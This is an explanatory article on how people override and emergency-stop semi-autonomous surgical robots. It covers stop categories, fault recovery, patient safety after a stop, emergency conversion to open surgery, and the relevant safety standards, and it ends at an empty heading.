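# Human Override and Emergency Stop in Semi-Autonomous Surgical Robots

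## What does it mean to override a surgical robot?

A surgical robot positions or moves instruments in a patient's body under software control. In most cases, a surgeon steers every movement from a console. A smaller group of semi-autonomous robots can perform part of an operation, such as milling bone to a plan or removing prostate tissue with a water jet, while a surgeon watches. Designers of these robots have to decide how a person can interrupt or overrule them while they are acting on their own. An override is any human command that takes precedence over what the robot is doing or is about to do.

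*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed research robot at Johns Hopkins University that cuts tumours out of kidney phantoms, which are hydrogel models cast from patients' scans. One arm lifts the tumour with a suction cup, while the other carries a camera and a needle that cuts with electric current. In eight operations with its full guidance, the robot made 77 cuts, re-examining the kidney as it went, and removed every tumour with a clean margin. In four comparison operations, the robot looked at the kidney only once, at the start. A person halted one of these because of "unacceptable tool proximity", and the team abandoned the trial. The log contains no emergency halt for the other three, and in all three the needle punctured the tumour.

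So a stop worked in one of four bad operations. The sample is tiny and the operations were on gel, but the result fits what Kilmer and colleagues say about tumour surgery in general, that a surgeon often cannot see a cut into the tumour when it happens and learns of it from the pathologist hours or days later.

### Stop, takeover and safety bypass

Suppose that the surgeon does see the needle go wrong and presses a button. The button might do any of three quite different things.

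Overriding a surgical robot may mean stopping it. On the kidney system, the supervisor can shut down the program that sends the arms their path. The cutting arm then begins a controlled stop within 0.002 seconds and the suction arm within 0.008 seconds. An assistant can also switch off outside control at the arms' own handset, after which the arms ignore all commands but still support their own weight, so the tools stay in place. Neither action turns off the current from the generator, which is not programmable, so the assistant keeps hold of its power cable and has to pull it. The cutting arm also stays still until the supervisor approves each cutting plan on a screen. Supervisors asked for a new plan 20 times in the eight successful operations.

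The button might instead hand the task to the surgeon, which is called a takeover. The surgeon has to do more in a takeover than in a stop, because they must continue from wherever the robot left off. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, expect takeovers to matter more as surgeons move from steering robots to supervising them. They argue that a supervising surgeon needs to keep track of the situation throughout and be able to step in quickly, with little disruption to the work.

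In a safety bypass, the machine has halted, raised an alarm or reached a limit, and a person orders it to continue. All three commands let a person overrule the machine, so all are called overrides. But a stop and a bypass have opposite effects on motion, so a rule that suits one can be dangerous for the other.

A rule that nobody may clear the same fault more than twice in an operation makes some sense, because a fault that keeps coming back probably has a cause that nobody has found. But the same cap on stops would leave a surgeon who had already stopped the robot twice, for good reasons, unable to halt a third error. In the kidney trials, there were 20 requests for a new plan in eight operations, so a limit of two per operation would have blocked at least four of them.

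Time limits also suit some overrides better than others. Permission to work past an alarm should perhaps expire after a while. But if a stop expires, the arm starts moving again, possibly while an assistant's fingers are in the wound, and if a takeover expires, the machine resumes in the middle of the surgeon's stitch. It may also be reasonable to let only the operating surgeon continue past a fault. On the kidney system, however, the assistant is the one who can cut the current, and reserving every override for the supervisor would remove that safeguard.

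### Levels of autonomy

How much there is to override depends on how much the robot does by itself. Researchers usually grade this on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The table follows the definitions of levels 0 to 4 in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues.

| Level | What the machine does | Example | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
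| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements, with no support or constraint | da Vinci, a console-operated robot for keyhole surgery | In hospitals |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or constrains the surgeon, who stays in control throughout | Mako, for joint replacement | In hospitals |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs one set task but cannot change the plan | AquaBeam, a waterjet for prostate tissue | In hospitals |
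| 3, conditional autonomy | Plans a task for the individual patient and can adjust the plan along the way | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | In hospitals |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans and performs a series of tasks, re-planning where necessary | SRT-H, a gallbladder robot, comes nearest | Laboratory only |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a surgeon | None | Does not exist |

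*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) is the latest systematic count of robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three at level 3 were a prostate biopsy system, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and the TSolution One.

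The count is nearly three years old, but more recent accounts are much the same. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (September 2026) reports that most FDA-cleared robots are still at level 1 and a limited subset has reached level 2. Dentistry has task autonomy too, and *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (July 2026) describes level 2 robots that prepare the bone or place the implant while a clinician supervises. SRT-H removed all eight gallbladders it attempted, completing 17 tasks each time, but it worked on tissue outside a living body. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that a living patient adds bleeding, moving tissue and anaesthesia.

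The grades are less firm than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues start their scale at level 1, so they put the da Vinci at level 1 and Attanasio and colleagues put it at level 0, but this difference matters little. A more interesting disagreement is over bone milling, which *Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 paper, puts at level 4 along with laser eye surgery because the machine alters tissue by itself, in a programmed sequence, once the surgeon has approved the settings. Attanasio and colleagues grade a machine by how far it can plan and re-plan, so a robot that faithfully mills to a fixed plan scores low on their test. For override, the *Surgery 4.0* test seems more important, since a cutter that moves without a hand on it needs a stop however simple its planning.

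Instead of rating autonomy with a single number, the technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1, as summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, divides it into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. On the kidney robot, software generates the cutting plan and the arms execute it, while a person approves or rejects the plan and monitors the result. Rejecting a plan is an override at the selection stage, and it has little consequence because nothing has moved yet. An emergency halt is an override at the monitoring stage, when the needle is already in the tissue.

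Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. That description fits some robots poorly, such as the TSolution One, which mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

### Kinds of stop

An emergency stop is a manual control of last resort that halts the machine, and somebody must deliberately reset it before the machine can move again. A protective stop is milder. The International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2019), defines it as an interruption that "allows a cessation of motion as a risk control measure" while the machine's programmable system stays able to help resume the operation. A person or the software can start one. Where the risk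 calls for it, designers can also make the stop switch off the energy at the instrument. They might want this for a machine like the kidney robot, whose arms can be still while a live needle is in the tissue.

A latched stop stays in force until someone explicitly clears it. The red emergency button on the da Vinci Si, an older model of that robot, is one example. According to a draft of the user manual from the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical (2014), pressing the button ends robotic control of the instruments and the camera, which stay in their last commanded position. Closed grips remain closed, though they may hold less firmly. The button stays lit until someone touches Recover on a screen. The categories overlap here, because an emergency stop that leaves the computers running and ready to resume has much in common with a protective stop.

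A safe state is a condition of the robot and its instruments in which waiting does not add unacceptable risk to the patient. Manufacturers do not always use the phrase this way. In 2015, when faulty position sensors from one batch were causing da Vinci Xi arms to halt, Intuitive Surgical told hospitals in *Faults on the da Vinci Xi Surgical System Patient Cart Arms* (2015) that the fault "leaves the system in a safe state". If the fault persisted, the surgical team was to disable the arm, then continue with three arms, abandon the procedure or convert to another technique. Intuitive had no reports of injury from the fault, but warned that converting might raise the patient's risk of complications. "Safe" here describes only the robot, because whether the patient can wait depends on what the arm was holding when it stopped.

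Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power, using the three categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Universal Robots, which makes the kidney robot's arms, explains these categories in its documentation.

- **Category 0** removes power at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop: each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
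- **Category 1** brings the arm to rest along its path, under power, and removes the power once it is still.
- **Category 2** also stops the arm under control, but Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* specifies that the drives keep their power afterwards.

In a factory, the moving machine is the danger, so the natural remedy is to cut its power. wenglor's *Stop Category*, an industrial supplier's glossary entry, therefore allows categories 0 and 1 for shutdowns in dangerous situations, but not category 2. This reasoning applies poorly to a robot arm with an instrument inside a patient. In the eight successful kidney operations, the closest point of the cut was on average 2.2 mm from the tumour, which leaves little room for an arm that strays as it brakes. The assistant's handset control on that robot leaves the arms powered and holding still, so its effect is closer to category 2 than to category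 0. The surgical standard's requirements for a stop are separate from these general categories.

### Recoverable and non-recoverable faults

The robot starts many halts itself. When a da Vinci Si detects a fault, it locks its arms, sounds a series of beeps and displays a message. The surgical team's options then depend on whether the fault is recoverable.

If the fault is recoverable, someone touches Recover and the system resumes after two seconds. This is a fairly limited safety bypass because fault detection stays on and the system halts again at once if the cause is still present. Clearing a fault without understanding it is still risky, since the arms may make uncontrolled movements of up to 2 cm, and the hand controls at the console up to 5 cm. If only one arm is faulty, the team can disable it and finish with the others, but the disabled arm stays off until the next restart.

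The robot also treats an emergency stop as a recoverable fault, so surgeons press the same Recover button to resume after a deliberate stop as they do to continue past an alarm. Limiting how often they can press it would restrict both. Limiting the red emergency stop button would cause a different harm, because staff also need it when the robot has no fault. Intuitive Surgical warns them to press it before opening an instrument's grips by hand, since the instrument may otherwise move.

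After a non-recoverable fault, the team must restart the system. Before restarting, they must take every instrument out of the patient, releasing by hand any that are gripping tissue. The camera may stay in. If removing an instrument is not clinically possible, Intuitive Surgical instructs the team to watch that arm closely in case it moves. The surgeon's console loses its picture during the restart. The emergency power-off button on the back of the patient cart cuts all power to the cart and its arms. This also causes a non-recoverable fault, so pressing that button, unlike pressing the red one, forces the team to restart the system.

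Even a restart may not help. ECRI's *Intuitive—da Vinci Si and Xi Surgical System Surgeon Side Consoles* (2017) relayed a recall notice about a circuit board whose failure could cause a non-recoverable fault or prevent the console from powering up. Intuitive had received no reports of injuries or deaths from it. A team facing such a failure has to remove the instruments, move the arms away from the patient, and convert to ordinary keyhole or open surgery.

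*The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, proposes that every automated function should have a declared handover plan, declared override rights and a named supervisor who is accountable for it. To write such a declaration, a designer would need to specify, separately for stops, takeovers and bypasses, who may give the command, how many times a person may use it in one operation, and how long it stays in force.

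## What happens to the patient when the robot stops?

After an emergency stop, the patient keeps breathing and bleeding with the instruments still in the body. How much harm follows depends on what the instruments were touching and what the arm does next. The arm may lose power, hold its position, or withdraw the instrument from the tissue, either with its own motors or with a person guiding it by hand.

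### What keeps a stopped arm in place

Once a robot arm has stopped, either brakes or motors must hold it up. Brakes clamp the joints and keep working without electricity, and on many robots springs close them when the power fails. In gravity compensation, the motors push back just hard enough to cancel the arm's weight, so the arm stays put but a nurse can still move it by hand. This method needs electricity. Nobody can push a braked arm aside until they release the brakes, and then they may have to support its weight.

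The effect of a power cut depends on which joints have brakes. The *User Manual* for one small industrial arm warns that losing power locks three joints but frees the wrist, so the tool may slowly sink. This design is sensible in a factory, because a free wrist is less likely to pinch a worker's hand, but inside an abdomen the sinking tool might come to rest on the bowel.

Each arm of Versius, a British robot for keyhole surgery, stands on a separate cart with its own battery. According to CMR Surgical's *Versius Surgical System User Manual* (2021), an arm that loses its connection to the console during surgery locks in position, and the battery supports it for at least 20 minutes. If the battery fails too, the arm may droop, "putting the patient in immediate danger". Someone must then hold the arm up while the team detaches the instrument, removes it from the patient and wheels the cart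 to a place where the arm can droop harmlessly.

Two-legged robots are the extreme case, because cutting the power makes a walking one fall over. Ordinary machine-safety rules assume that a machine is safe once its power is off, a mismatch that Ding, Cui and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied a humanoid that carries small cubes between workstations. Its safe state is a standstill that its balancing software has to maintain. Stopping too sharply can also topple the robot, and if it has one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. The researchers interrupted the robot's communications 12 times, and it reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds each time.

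Unlike a humanoid robot, a surgical arm on a heavy cart will not fall over when it stops. But if only its motors are holding the arm up, a power failure can let it drop onto the patient. Surgical robots have an advantage over humanoids because designers can add brakes as a fallback.

### Stop buttons on marketed robots

Versius has a stop button on every cart and another on the console's armrest. Pressing any of them locks all the connected arms, which then stop responding to the surgeon's hand controllers. Pressing Resume returns each arm to its previous mode. CMR Surgical reminds users that the arms may have been in different modes, so whoever presses Resume should know what each arm was doing. The stop does not reach a cart that has come unplugged from the console, and the button on a newly connected cart does not work until that cart has fully started up.

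When a fault in one Versius arm triggers a medium-priority alarm, only that arm locks and the surgeon can continue with the others. If the locked arm holds the camera, surgery has to wait until the team recovers or replaces the arm.

The Mako guides a surgeon's saw during joint replacement. Stryker's *Mako System User Guide* explains that the emergency stop locks the brakes in the arm's joints and prevents the arm from moving. To restart, staff twist the stop button to release it, then hold down an enable button until the brakes release. The arm can move when they do, so Stryker tells staff to keep hold of it. A separate brake-release button lets staff move a locked arm by hand.

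This design seems fairly safe for bone cutting, because a blade stopped in bone does little further harm if the leg stays still, and the brakes work without power. The choice between power-off, hold and withdrawal matters much more in soft tissue.

### A clamped vessel and a half-finished stitch

Suppose a robot's grasper is closed on a torn artery and is the only thing preventing heavy bleeding. Holding position is the best response, but someone has to keep watching the artery, since the jaws of a da Vinci Si may grip less firmly after an emergency stop. If the power fails and the arm sags, the closed jaws pull on the artery. Withdrawing the grasper is the worst response, because it either tears the artery or lets go of it.

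Surgical teams need manual grip release, a way to open jaws that the motors can no longer move. On Versius, someone takes the instrument off the arm and pushes two metal fins on its side. If a da Vinci stapler sticks on tissue, Intuitive Surgical tells staff to press the emergency stop, insert a small tool and turn it about a quarter turn to open the jaws. For the da Vinci Si, the company warns that turning the release tool too far or the wrong way can move the instrument. If the jaws are holding a bleeding artery, the team should release them only after someone else has control of the bleeding.

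If the robot stops with a needle halfway through a stitch and the arm holds still, the needle stays in its track and the surgeon has time to think. In a power cut, the jaws might release the needle in the tissue, or the arm might sag and lever the needle against it. Surgical needles are usually curved, so pulling one straight back would tear the tissue. The surgeon has to rotate it out along its curve or finish the stitch.

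Both of these movements need the robot's wrist. A stop that lets the surgeon regain control quickly is therefore much better than one that forces a restart, since a da Vinci Si team has to take the instruments out before restarting. Without the wrist, someone at the bedside would have to open the jaws, leave the needle where it is and retrieve it with an ordinary keyhole instrument. Moving the robot's instrument by hand is also awkward because it pivots where it enters the body, and CMR Surgical warns that the tip may move further than the end the person is holding.

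A straight biopsy needle is easier to deal with. If it has gone too deep, backing it out along its own track may well be the least harmful response.

### Why energy needs its own stop

Many surgical instruments cut or seal tissue with electric current. Stopping an electrode with the current still on may be worse than letting it move, because all the heat then goes into one spot. Withdrawing it with the current on could burn a second path. Cutting all power stops the current, but the arm may sag, and Intuitive Surgical's *SynchroSeal Instruments and Accessories User Manual Addendum* (2023) warns that an electrode can stay hot enough to burn after the current is off. For a cutting tip, the best sequence is probably to switch off the current at once, hold the arm in place, and then let the surgeon lift the tip a few millimetres off the tissue.

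Sealing a blood vessel is an exception. SynchroSeal, an instrument for the da Vinci X and Xi, seals vessels up to 5 mm wide by applying current and pressure for a set time. Intuitive Surgical instructs surgeons to let each cycle run until the generator sounds its success tone, and to be careful about opening the jaws after an error tone because the seal may be incomplete. The instrument will not start a cycle while the robot has a fault, so the surgeon has to clear the fault and then run a complete new cycle.

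If the X and Xi treat an emergency stop as a fault, as the Si does, stopping the robot partway through sealing an artery leaves the artery partly sealed, and the surgeon has no current to finish the seal until someone clears the stop. The jaws should stay closed in the meantime. They also spring closed when someone takes the instrument off the arm, so staff have to check that no tissue is in or near them before detaching it.

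Other machines also separate motion from cutting. On the Mako, a covered override button lets the surgeon use the cutting handpiece freehand if the arm fails, but it works only after someone has engaged the emergency stop. The cutter can then run while the arm is locked, so an engaged emergency stop does not prove that the cutter is off. Stryker's *Mako Total Knee* also describes an automatic switch-off intended to keep the sawblade from cutting outside the planned area. This stops the cutting but not the arm.

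The AquaBeam waterjet uses a motor system to move the nozzle and a separate high-pressure pump to power the jet, according to a regulatory summary republished by Innolitics. Stopping only the nozzle would leave the jet cutting deeper in one place, so an emergency stop for such a machine has to stop the pump as well.

### The ARTS platform

In *ARTS*, published in November 2026, Ge, Kim and colleagues describe a research robot that shows how designers can divide these controls. Other laboratories can build it for about $137,000 from parts they can buy. Two of its arms hold da Vinci instruments and a third holds the camera. It has three kinds of emergency control.

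- **The supervisor's button** brings all three arms to a Category 2 stop. They hold their pose under power, without sagging, and cannot move again until someone performs a separate reset. The button is wired to the arm controllers through a safety relay, so it does not depend on the platform's software.
- **The emergency stop on each arm's handheld pendant** cuts that arm's power.
- **The generator's own power switch** stops the electric current. In ordinary use, the surgeon's pedals or the software turn the current on and off.

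This division makes sense for a surgeon who is holding a vessel or placing a stitch, since the easiest button to reach also has the gentlest effect. It works less well when the tip is live. If the software has the current on when the supervisor presses the button, the tip could stop in the tissue and keep burning until someone switches off the generator. One solution would be for the supervisor's button to cut the current too, except during a vessel seal.

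Ge and colleagues tested the button ten times at each of four speeds. After the press, the tool travelled 0.72 mm when it was moving at 10 mm per second, 1.46 mm at 20 mm per second and 7.76 mm at 100 mm per second. Each distance is roughly what the tool would cover in 0.07 to 0.08 seconds at the speed it was moving before the press. The longest is more than three times the average gap between cut and tumour in the successful kidney operations. The figures come from the arm controller's own stop report and don't include the time a person takes to notice a problem and press the button.

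The software also halts all the arms if any two monitored parts come within 20 mm of each other. These include the upper instrument shafts but not the tips, which have to work close together. This check never stopped an arm when three experts and three novices used the robot to move small triangles between pegs.

ARTS could withdraw an instrument automatically only part of the way. Its software keeps at least 5 mm of the instrument's shaft beyond the pivot point, so it could lift the tip off the tissue but not take the instrument out of the body. To prevent a jump when the surgeon takes control again, an arm re-engages only if the surgeon's handle is within 10 degrees of the instrument's orientation. The headset sensor that detects when the surgeon has looked away has a noticeable delay, which Ge and colleagues have not measured, and the instrument can move during that delay.

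### Organs that move

Once stopped, the ARTS tool drifted by no more than 0.014 mm, but a patient's organs keep moving. The liver and kidneys slide up and down with each breath, often by a centimetre or more, and the heart moves with every beat. A rigid instrument that holds its position can therefore scrape, stab or tear an organ that moves against it.

Cutting the power does not remove the risk to a moving organ. If brakes lock the joints, the instrument stays rigid. If the joints are free, the instrument can follow the organ's movement, but part of the arm's weight may rest on the organ. When the tip is not holding or piercing anything, withdrawing it a short distance is probably best. When the tip is embedded, gravity compensation may be the least harmful option, because the arm supports its own weight while yielding to the organ. The anaesthetist can also pause the ventilator briefly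 to keep the liver or kidney still, though this does not stop the heart's motion.

Some robots track the tissue and move with it. Stopping the robot also ends the tracking, which is a loss if the tracking was working but helps if it was causing the problem. Stryker warns that if someone moves the Mako's camera while the arm is inside its cutting boundary, the arm may move outside the incision. In that case, the arm should stop following the camera immediately.

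The whole patient can move too. *When the Robot Malfunctions*, from the American association of operating-room nurses (AORN), recommends disabling the operating table's controls once the robot is docked, so that nobody tilts the patient against instruments fixed in place.

### From stop to open surgery

If the team cannot resume, it has to undock the robot and convert to ordinary keyhole or open surgery. On Versius, the surgeon uses the console to release any tissue and straighten the instruments, then leaves to scrub. At each cart, the bedside team sets the arm to its instrument-change mode, checks that the tip is clear, guides the instrument out through its port and detaches it. They then release the cart's brake and wheel it away. In an emergency, they can move the cart with the instrument still attached. CMR Surgical warns that conversion may take longer than usual because the carts stand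 close to the patient.

With the da Vinci Si, the team must also disconnect the arms from the cannulas, the tubes through which the instruments enter the body. If the robot loses mains power, its battery is meant only to help the team remove the equipment safely, and Intuitive Surgical says not to use it to continue the operation. If all power is gone, staff can push the arms aside by force.

*Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, a 2024 study from the University of Massachusetts, timed these steps. Six operating teams responded to a simulated haemorrhage, which a surgeon created by cutting the pulmonary artery in a pig heart-and-lung model.

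| Step | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| From the decision to convert until the surgeon is at the bedside | 132 seconds | 90–193 seconds |
| From the first instrument's removal to the last | 216 seconds | 89–266 seconds |
| From the order to undock until all arms are stowed | 71 seconds | 31–214 seconds |

The steps may overlap, so adding the averages could overstate the total. Removing the instruments took most of the time, but rushing this step is risky. The team that removed them fastest, in 89 seconds, failed to keep pressure on the bleeding artery while doing so. It was also the slowest to undock, and staff stowing the robot got in the surgeons' way.

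Such emergencies are rare. *Emergency conversions in robotic thoracic surgery* (Donaldson and Reisenauer, 2026) cites a US database of lung operations from 2015 to 2018, in which surgeons converted 6% of robotic lobectomies (removals of a lobe of the lung) and 11% of those done by ordinary keyhole surgery. Emergencies made up 17.9% of the robotic conversions and 9.6% of the others, or about 1.1% of operations with either method, so the robot does not seem to have caused more emergency conversions. In a robotic operation, however, the surgeon starts out away from the patient.

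When a patient bleeds heavily during robotic chest surgery, surgeons at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts use the robot to control the bleeding until an assistant can take over. *Emergency Conversion Preparedness Is Paramount in Robotic Thoracic Surgery* (Shehata, Watkins and Servais, 2025) describes how the surgeon presses on the bleed with a robotic instrument and announces the conversion to open surgery. An assistant then makes a small opening in the chest and presses on the bleed with a sponge on a stick. The surgeon leaves the console to scrub only once the assistant is applying pressure. The team then undocks the robot and enlarges the opening. They keep the camera in until they have access through the chest wall, because removing it earlier would leave them unable to see the bleed.

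Experts disagree about handing over the pressure in this way. Donaldson and Reisenauer discuss a panel of 21 experienced surgeons that required 70% agreement for consensus. Fifteen (about 71%) supported leaving one robotic instrument pressed on the bleed while the team undocks the other arms, and 14 (about 67%) accepted passing the pressure to an assistant before the surgeon leaves the console. This one-vote difference is weak evidence for preferring either method. Donaldson and Reisenauer suggest that the choice depends largely on how well the instrument controls the bleeding and how capable the assistant is.

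Leaving one instrument in place requires a robot that can hold one arm still while people remove the others. Cutting power to the whole patient cart would make this unreliable, because on a robot like the da Vinci Si someone could accidentally push the remaining arm aside.

### The least harmful stop in each phase

The table below gives judgements based on these manuals and on how the machines work. A surgeon who can see the tissue may have good reason to act differently.

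| Phase of the operation | What the arm should do | What should happen to the energy or cutter | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning an arm outside the body | Brake; power-off is acceptable if the brakes can carry the arm | Keep it off | Check that nobody is under the arm |
| Gripping or pressing on a bleeding vessel | Hold under power, with the grip unchanged | Turn it off | Have someone else control the bleeding before releasing the grip |
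| Stitching | Hold under power, with the wrist ready for use | Keep it off | Finish the stitch or rotate the needle out |
| Cutting with electric current | Hold, then withdraw slightly | Turn it off at once | Keep the hot tip away from other tissue |
| Sealing a vessel | Hold, with the jaws closed | Finish the cycle, unless the jaws are on the wrong tissue | Repeat the full cycle if the stop interrupted it |
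| Sawing or milling bone | Lock the brakes | Stop the cutter at the same time | Guide the tool out once it is still |
| Cutting with a water jet | Stop the nozzle | Stop the pump at the same time | Check the depth of the cut before resuming |
| Working on a moving organ, with the tip free | Withdraw slightly | Turn it off | Wait clear of the organ |
| Working on a moving organ, with the tip embedded | Support the arm's weight but let it follow the organ | Turn it off | Pause the ventilator if that would help, and remove the tip by hand |
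| Undocking during a bleed | Hold the arm that is pressing on the bleed and release the others | Turn it off | Keep the camera in until the team can see the bleed directly |

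## What do standards and regulators require of a stop?

Laws, voluntary standards and official guidance deal with stopping a surgical robot, but only the laws bind a manufacturer directly. In the European Union, the main laws are the Medical Device Regulation and the Machinery Directive, and part of the AI Act will follow in 2028. In the United States, a manufacturer needs FDA authorisation before selling a surgical robot, and the FDA can attach binding conditions called special controls.

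The FDA's guidance documents carry less force. The FDA's standard wording defines "should" in a guidance as "suggested or recommended, but not required". Technical standards are voluntary too. The IEC publishes its standards as recommendations, and uses "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to claim compliance. Manufacturers still take standards seriously because following one is usually the easiest way to persuade a regulator that a device is safe.

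### The emergency stop on ordinary machinery

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the general standard for emergency stops. It applies to all machines except hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop must be available and working at all times. It takes priority over every other function and operating mode, but it must not disable other protections, such as a means of freeing a trapped person. A single human action must trigger it. The machine stays stopped until someone resets the stop device by hand, and the reset must only permit a restart, not cause one. Designers also cannot substitute an emergency stop for guards, sensors and other safeguards.

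These rules do not allow a rate limit on emergency stops. If a robot did not respond to the fourth press of its red button, the stop would not be available at all times. The rules also prohibit a stop that expires, because a stop that lapsed after a minute would end without a manual reset. But ISO 13850 does not limit the conditions that a manufacturer or hospital can attach to restarting. The standard would allow a rule that someone must inspect the robot after its third emergency stop before anyone restarts it. It seems much safer to put a limit there than on the stop itself.

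A requirement that is harder to meet in surgery is that the stop must not create additional hazards. The operator should be able to press the button without first working out what it will do. In a factory, a designer can usually ensure this by choosing a suitable deceleration and shutdown sequence, but a surgical robot's designer can't guarantee it because the least harmful way to stop changes with the phase of the operation.

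Some of the robots described earlier would fit ISO 13850 poorly. The standard allows only category 0 and category 1 emergency stops, which both end with the power off. The supervisor's button on the ARTS research platform triggers a category 2 stop, so it would not qualify as an emergency stop, even though it suits a robot holding a vessel. On the da Vinci Si, one touch of Recover both resets and restarts the robot, steps that ISO 13850 keeps separate. The Mako comes closer to the standard because it has a separate control for each.

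The da Vinci's departure matters less than it might seem, because the instruments still don't move until the surgeon moves them. Combining the reset with the restart would be dangerous on a robot that resumed cutting by itself.

ISO 13850 also requires designers to prevent people from confusing working stop buttons with inactive ones on detachable control stations, for instance by lighting only the working ones. The same confusion can arise in an operating theatre, because the stop button on a newly connected Versius cart does not work at first.

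### How the machinery rules reach medical devices

European law applies rules similar to those in ISO 13850 to some medical devices, although the standard does not govern medical devices directly. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device that is also machinery must meet the Machinery Directive's safety requirements wherever these are more specific than the Regulation's own. The Directive requires an emergency stop that is available at all times, backs up other safeguards without replacing them, and stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it. A new Machinery Regulation with much the same emergency stop requirements is due to replace the Directive in January 2027.

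Two provisions of the Directive suit surgery quite well. It exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it requires the stop to trigger protective movements, or let someone trigger them, where necessary. Lifting a hot electrode a few millimetres off the tissue could be one such movement, so a manufacturer has a reasonable legal argument for a stop that does more than cut the power.

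IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, has a clause on emergency stopping devices that applies only where the manufacturer considers one necessary. The device must be red, within easy reach and triggered by a single action, and using it must not introduce a further mechanical hazard. The equipment must then stay disabled until someone takes a deliberate action different from the one that stopped it, so neither a second press of the same button nor a timer can restart it.

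The same clause requires that the operator's proximity and response "can be relied upon to prevent harm". The punctured tumours in the kidney trials suggest that this requirement is hard to meet. A stop button is a weak safeguard against an error that the operator may not see, and under IEC 60601-1 a manufacturer would need some other protection against it.

### IEC 80601-2-77, the standard for surgical robots

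IEC 80601-2-77 adapts the general medical standard to "robotically assisted surgical equipment". According to the IEC, regulators objected to the word "robot" because it implied that the machine, rather than the surgeon, performed the operation. The working group agreed that the equipment only assists a surgeon, who keeps "some level of control or supervision". "Supervision" is broad enough to cover a machine that cuts by itself, and one of the standard's two example set-ups is a bone-milling robot.

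The standard covers basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety means freedom from physical hazards such as electric shock or being crushed by an arm. Essential performance is any clinical function whose loss or deterioration would create an unacceptable risk. Stopping a robot can bring the two into conflict. Cutting power to an arm might protect a nurse beside it, but if the arm is pressing on a bleeding vessel, the patient needs that pressure to continue. A manufacturer that treats this holding function as essential performance must specify how far it may deteriorate in normal use and after a single fault.

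Two of the standard's annexes deal with stopping. Both are informative, meaning they explain but add no requirements. Annex CC describes the different stopping functions. The distinction between emergency and protective stops is familiar from factory robots, and the 2011 edition of their safety standard, ISO 10218-1, defines the two as follows.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
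| What starts it | A person | A person or an automatic system |
| How it ends | Manual reset only | Manual or automatic reset |
| How often people use it | Infrequently | Anywhere from every work cycle to infrequently |
| What it does | Removes energy from all hazards | Brings the particular hazard under control |

"Infrequently" in this table describes expected use and doesn't limit how often a team may press the emergency stop. If a team presses it several times in one operation, though, the robot probably lacks a good protective stop, or its automatic safeguards miss too many hazards. Blocking further presses would fix neither problem.

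Annex BB gives equations for the "overall system stopping performance" and for minimum distances. Both terms come from machinery safety, where ISO 13855 (2010) uses this formula to decide how far a light curtain or other sensor must be from a dangerous machine:

S = K × (t₁ + t₂) + C

Here S is the minimum distance and K is a person's approach speed. The time t₁ runs from when the sensor is triggered to when it sends its stop signal, and t₂ runs from that signal until the danger has ended. C is an allowance for how far a hand could reach past the sensor before triggering it.

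In surgery, the tool approaches the tissue, so K is the tool's speed. Suppose software on the ARTS platform needs 0.05 seconds to detect that an instrument has crossed a boundary. At 20 mm per second, the instrument would travel 1 mm before detection and, based on the platform's stopping tests, another 1.46 mm after the stop command. The boundary would have to be about 2.5 mm from the tissue it protects, which is more than the average 2.2 mm gap between cut and tumour in the successful kidney operations. At 10 mm per second, the boundary could be about 1.2 mm away, so slowing the tool near a tumour may protect the patient more than improving the stop button.

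### The 2023 amendment and the 2026 draft

The 2023 amendment to IEC 80601-2-77 mainly updates references to other standards and the rules on electromagnetic disturbance and indicator lights. On robots that cut with electric current, a team that has just stopped an arm can use the lights to check whether its tip is still live. According to the IEC, a yellow light shows that cutting is active, and a blue light shows that coagulation (sealing tissue with heat) is active.

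Yellow is somewhat ambiguous, because it may also mean that the operator should respond promptly. The amendment allows this double use only if the manufacturer's usability work shows that it does not create an unacceptable risk. The IEC recommended that countries wait at least three years before making the amendment mandatory, a period that ended in November 2026.

A full revision is now an IEC committee draft for vote, so national committees can still comment on it and manufacturers cannot yet treat it as the current standard. The draft's scope includes the conditions under which parts of a robotic system interact. If another standard covers one of those parts, such as an electrosurgical generator or an operating table, that standard applies as well. On a machine like the kidney robot, the arms and the generator would come under different standards, and somebody would still need to decide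 whether one button should stop both.

### Guidance on autonomy

IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017), a technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy, divides autonomy into four parts, which can help a designer work out where each override belongs. Its working group defined medical robots as such equipment. The later working group for IEC 80601-2-77 found that some surgical systems have no autonomy, which was another reason not to call them robots.

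IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it contains only guidance and cannot require robots above a certain degree of autonomy to have a stop or a takeover control.

### The FDA's draft guidance

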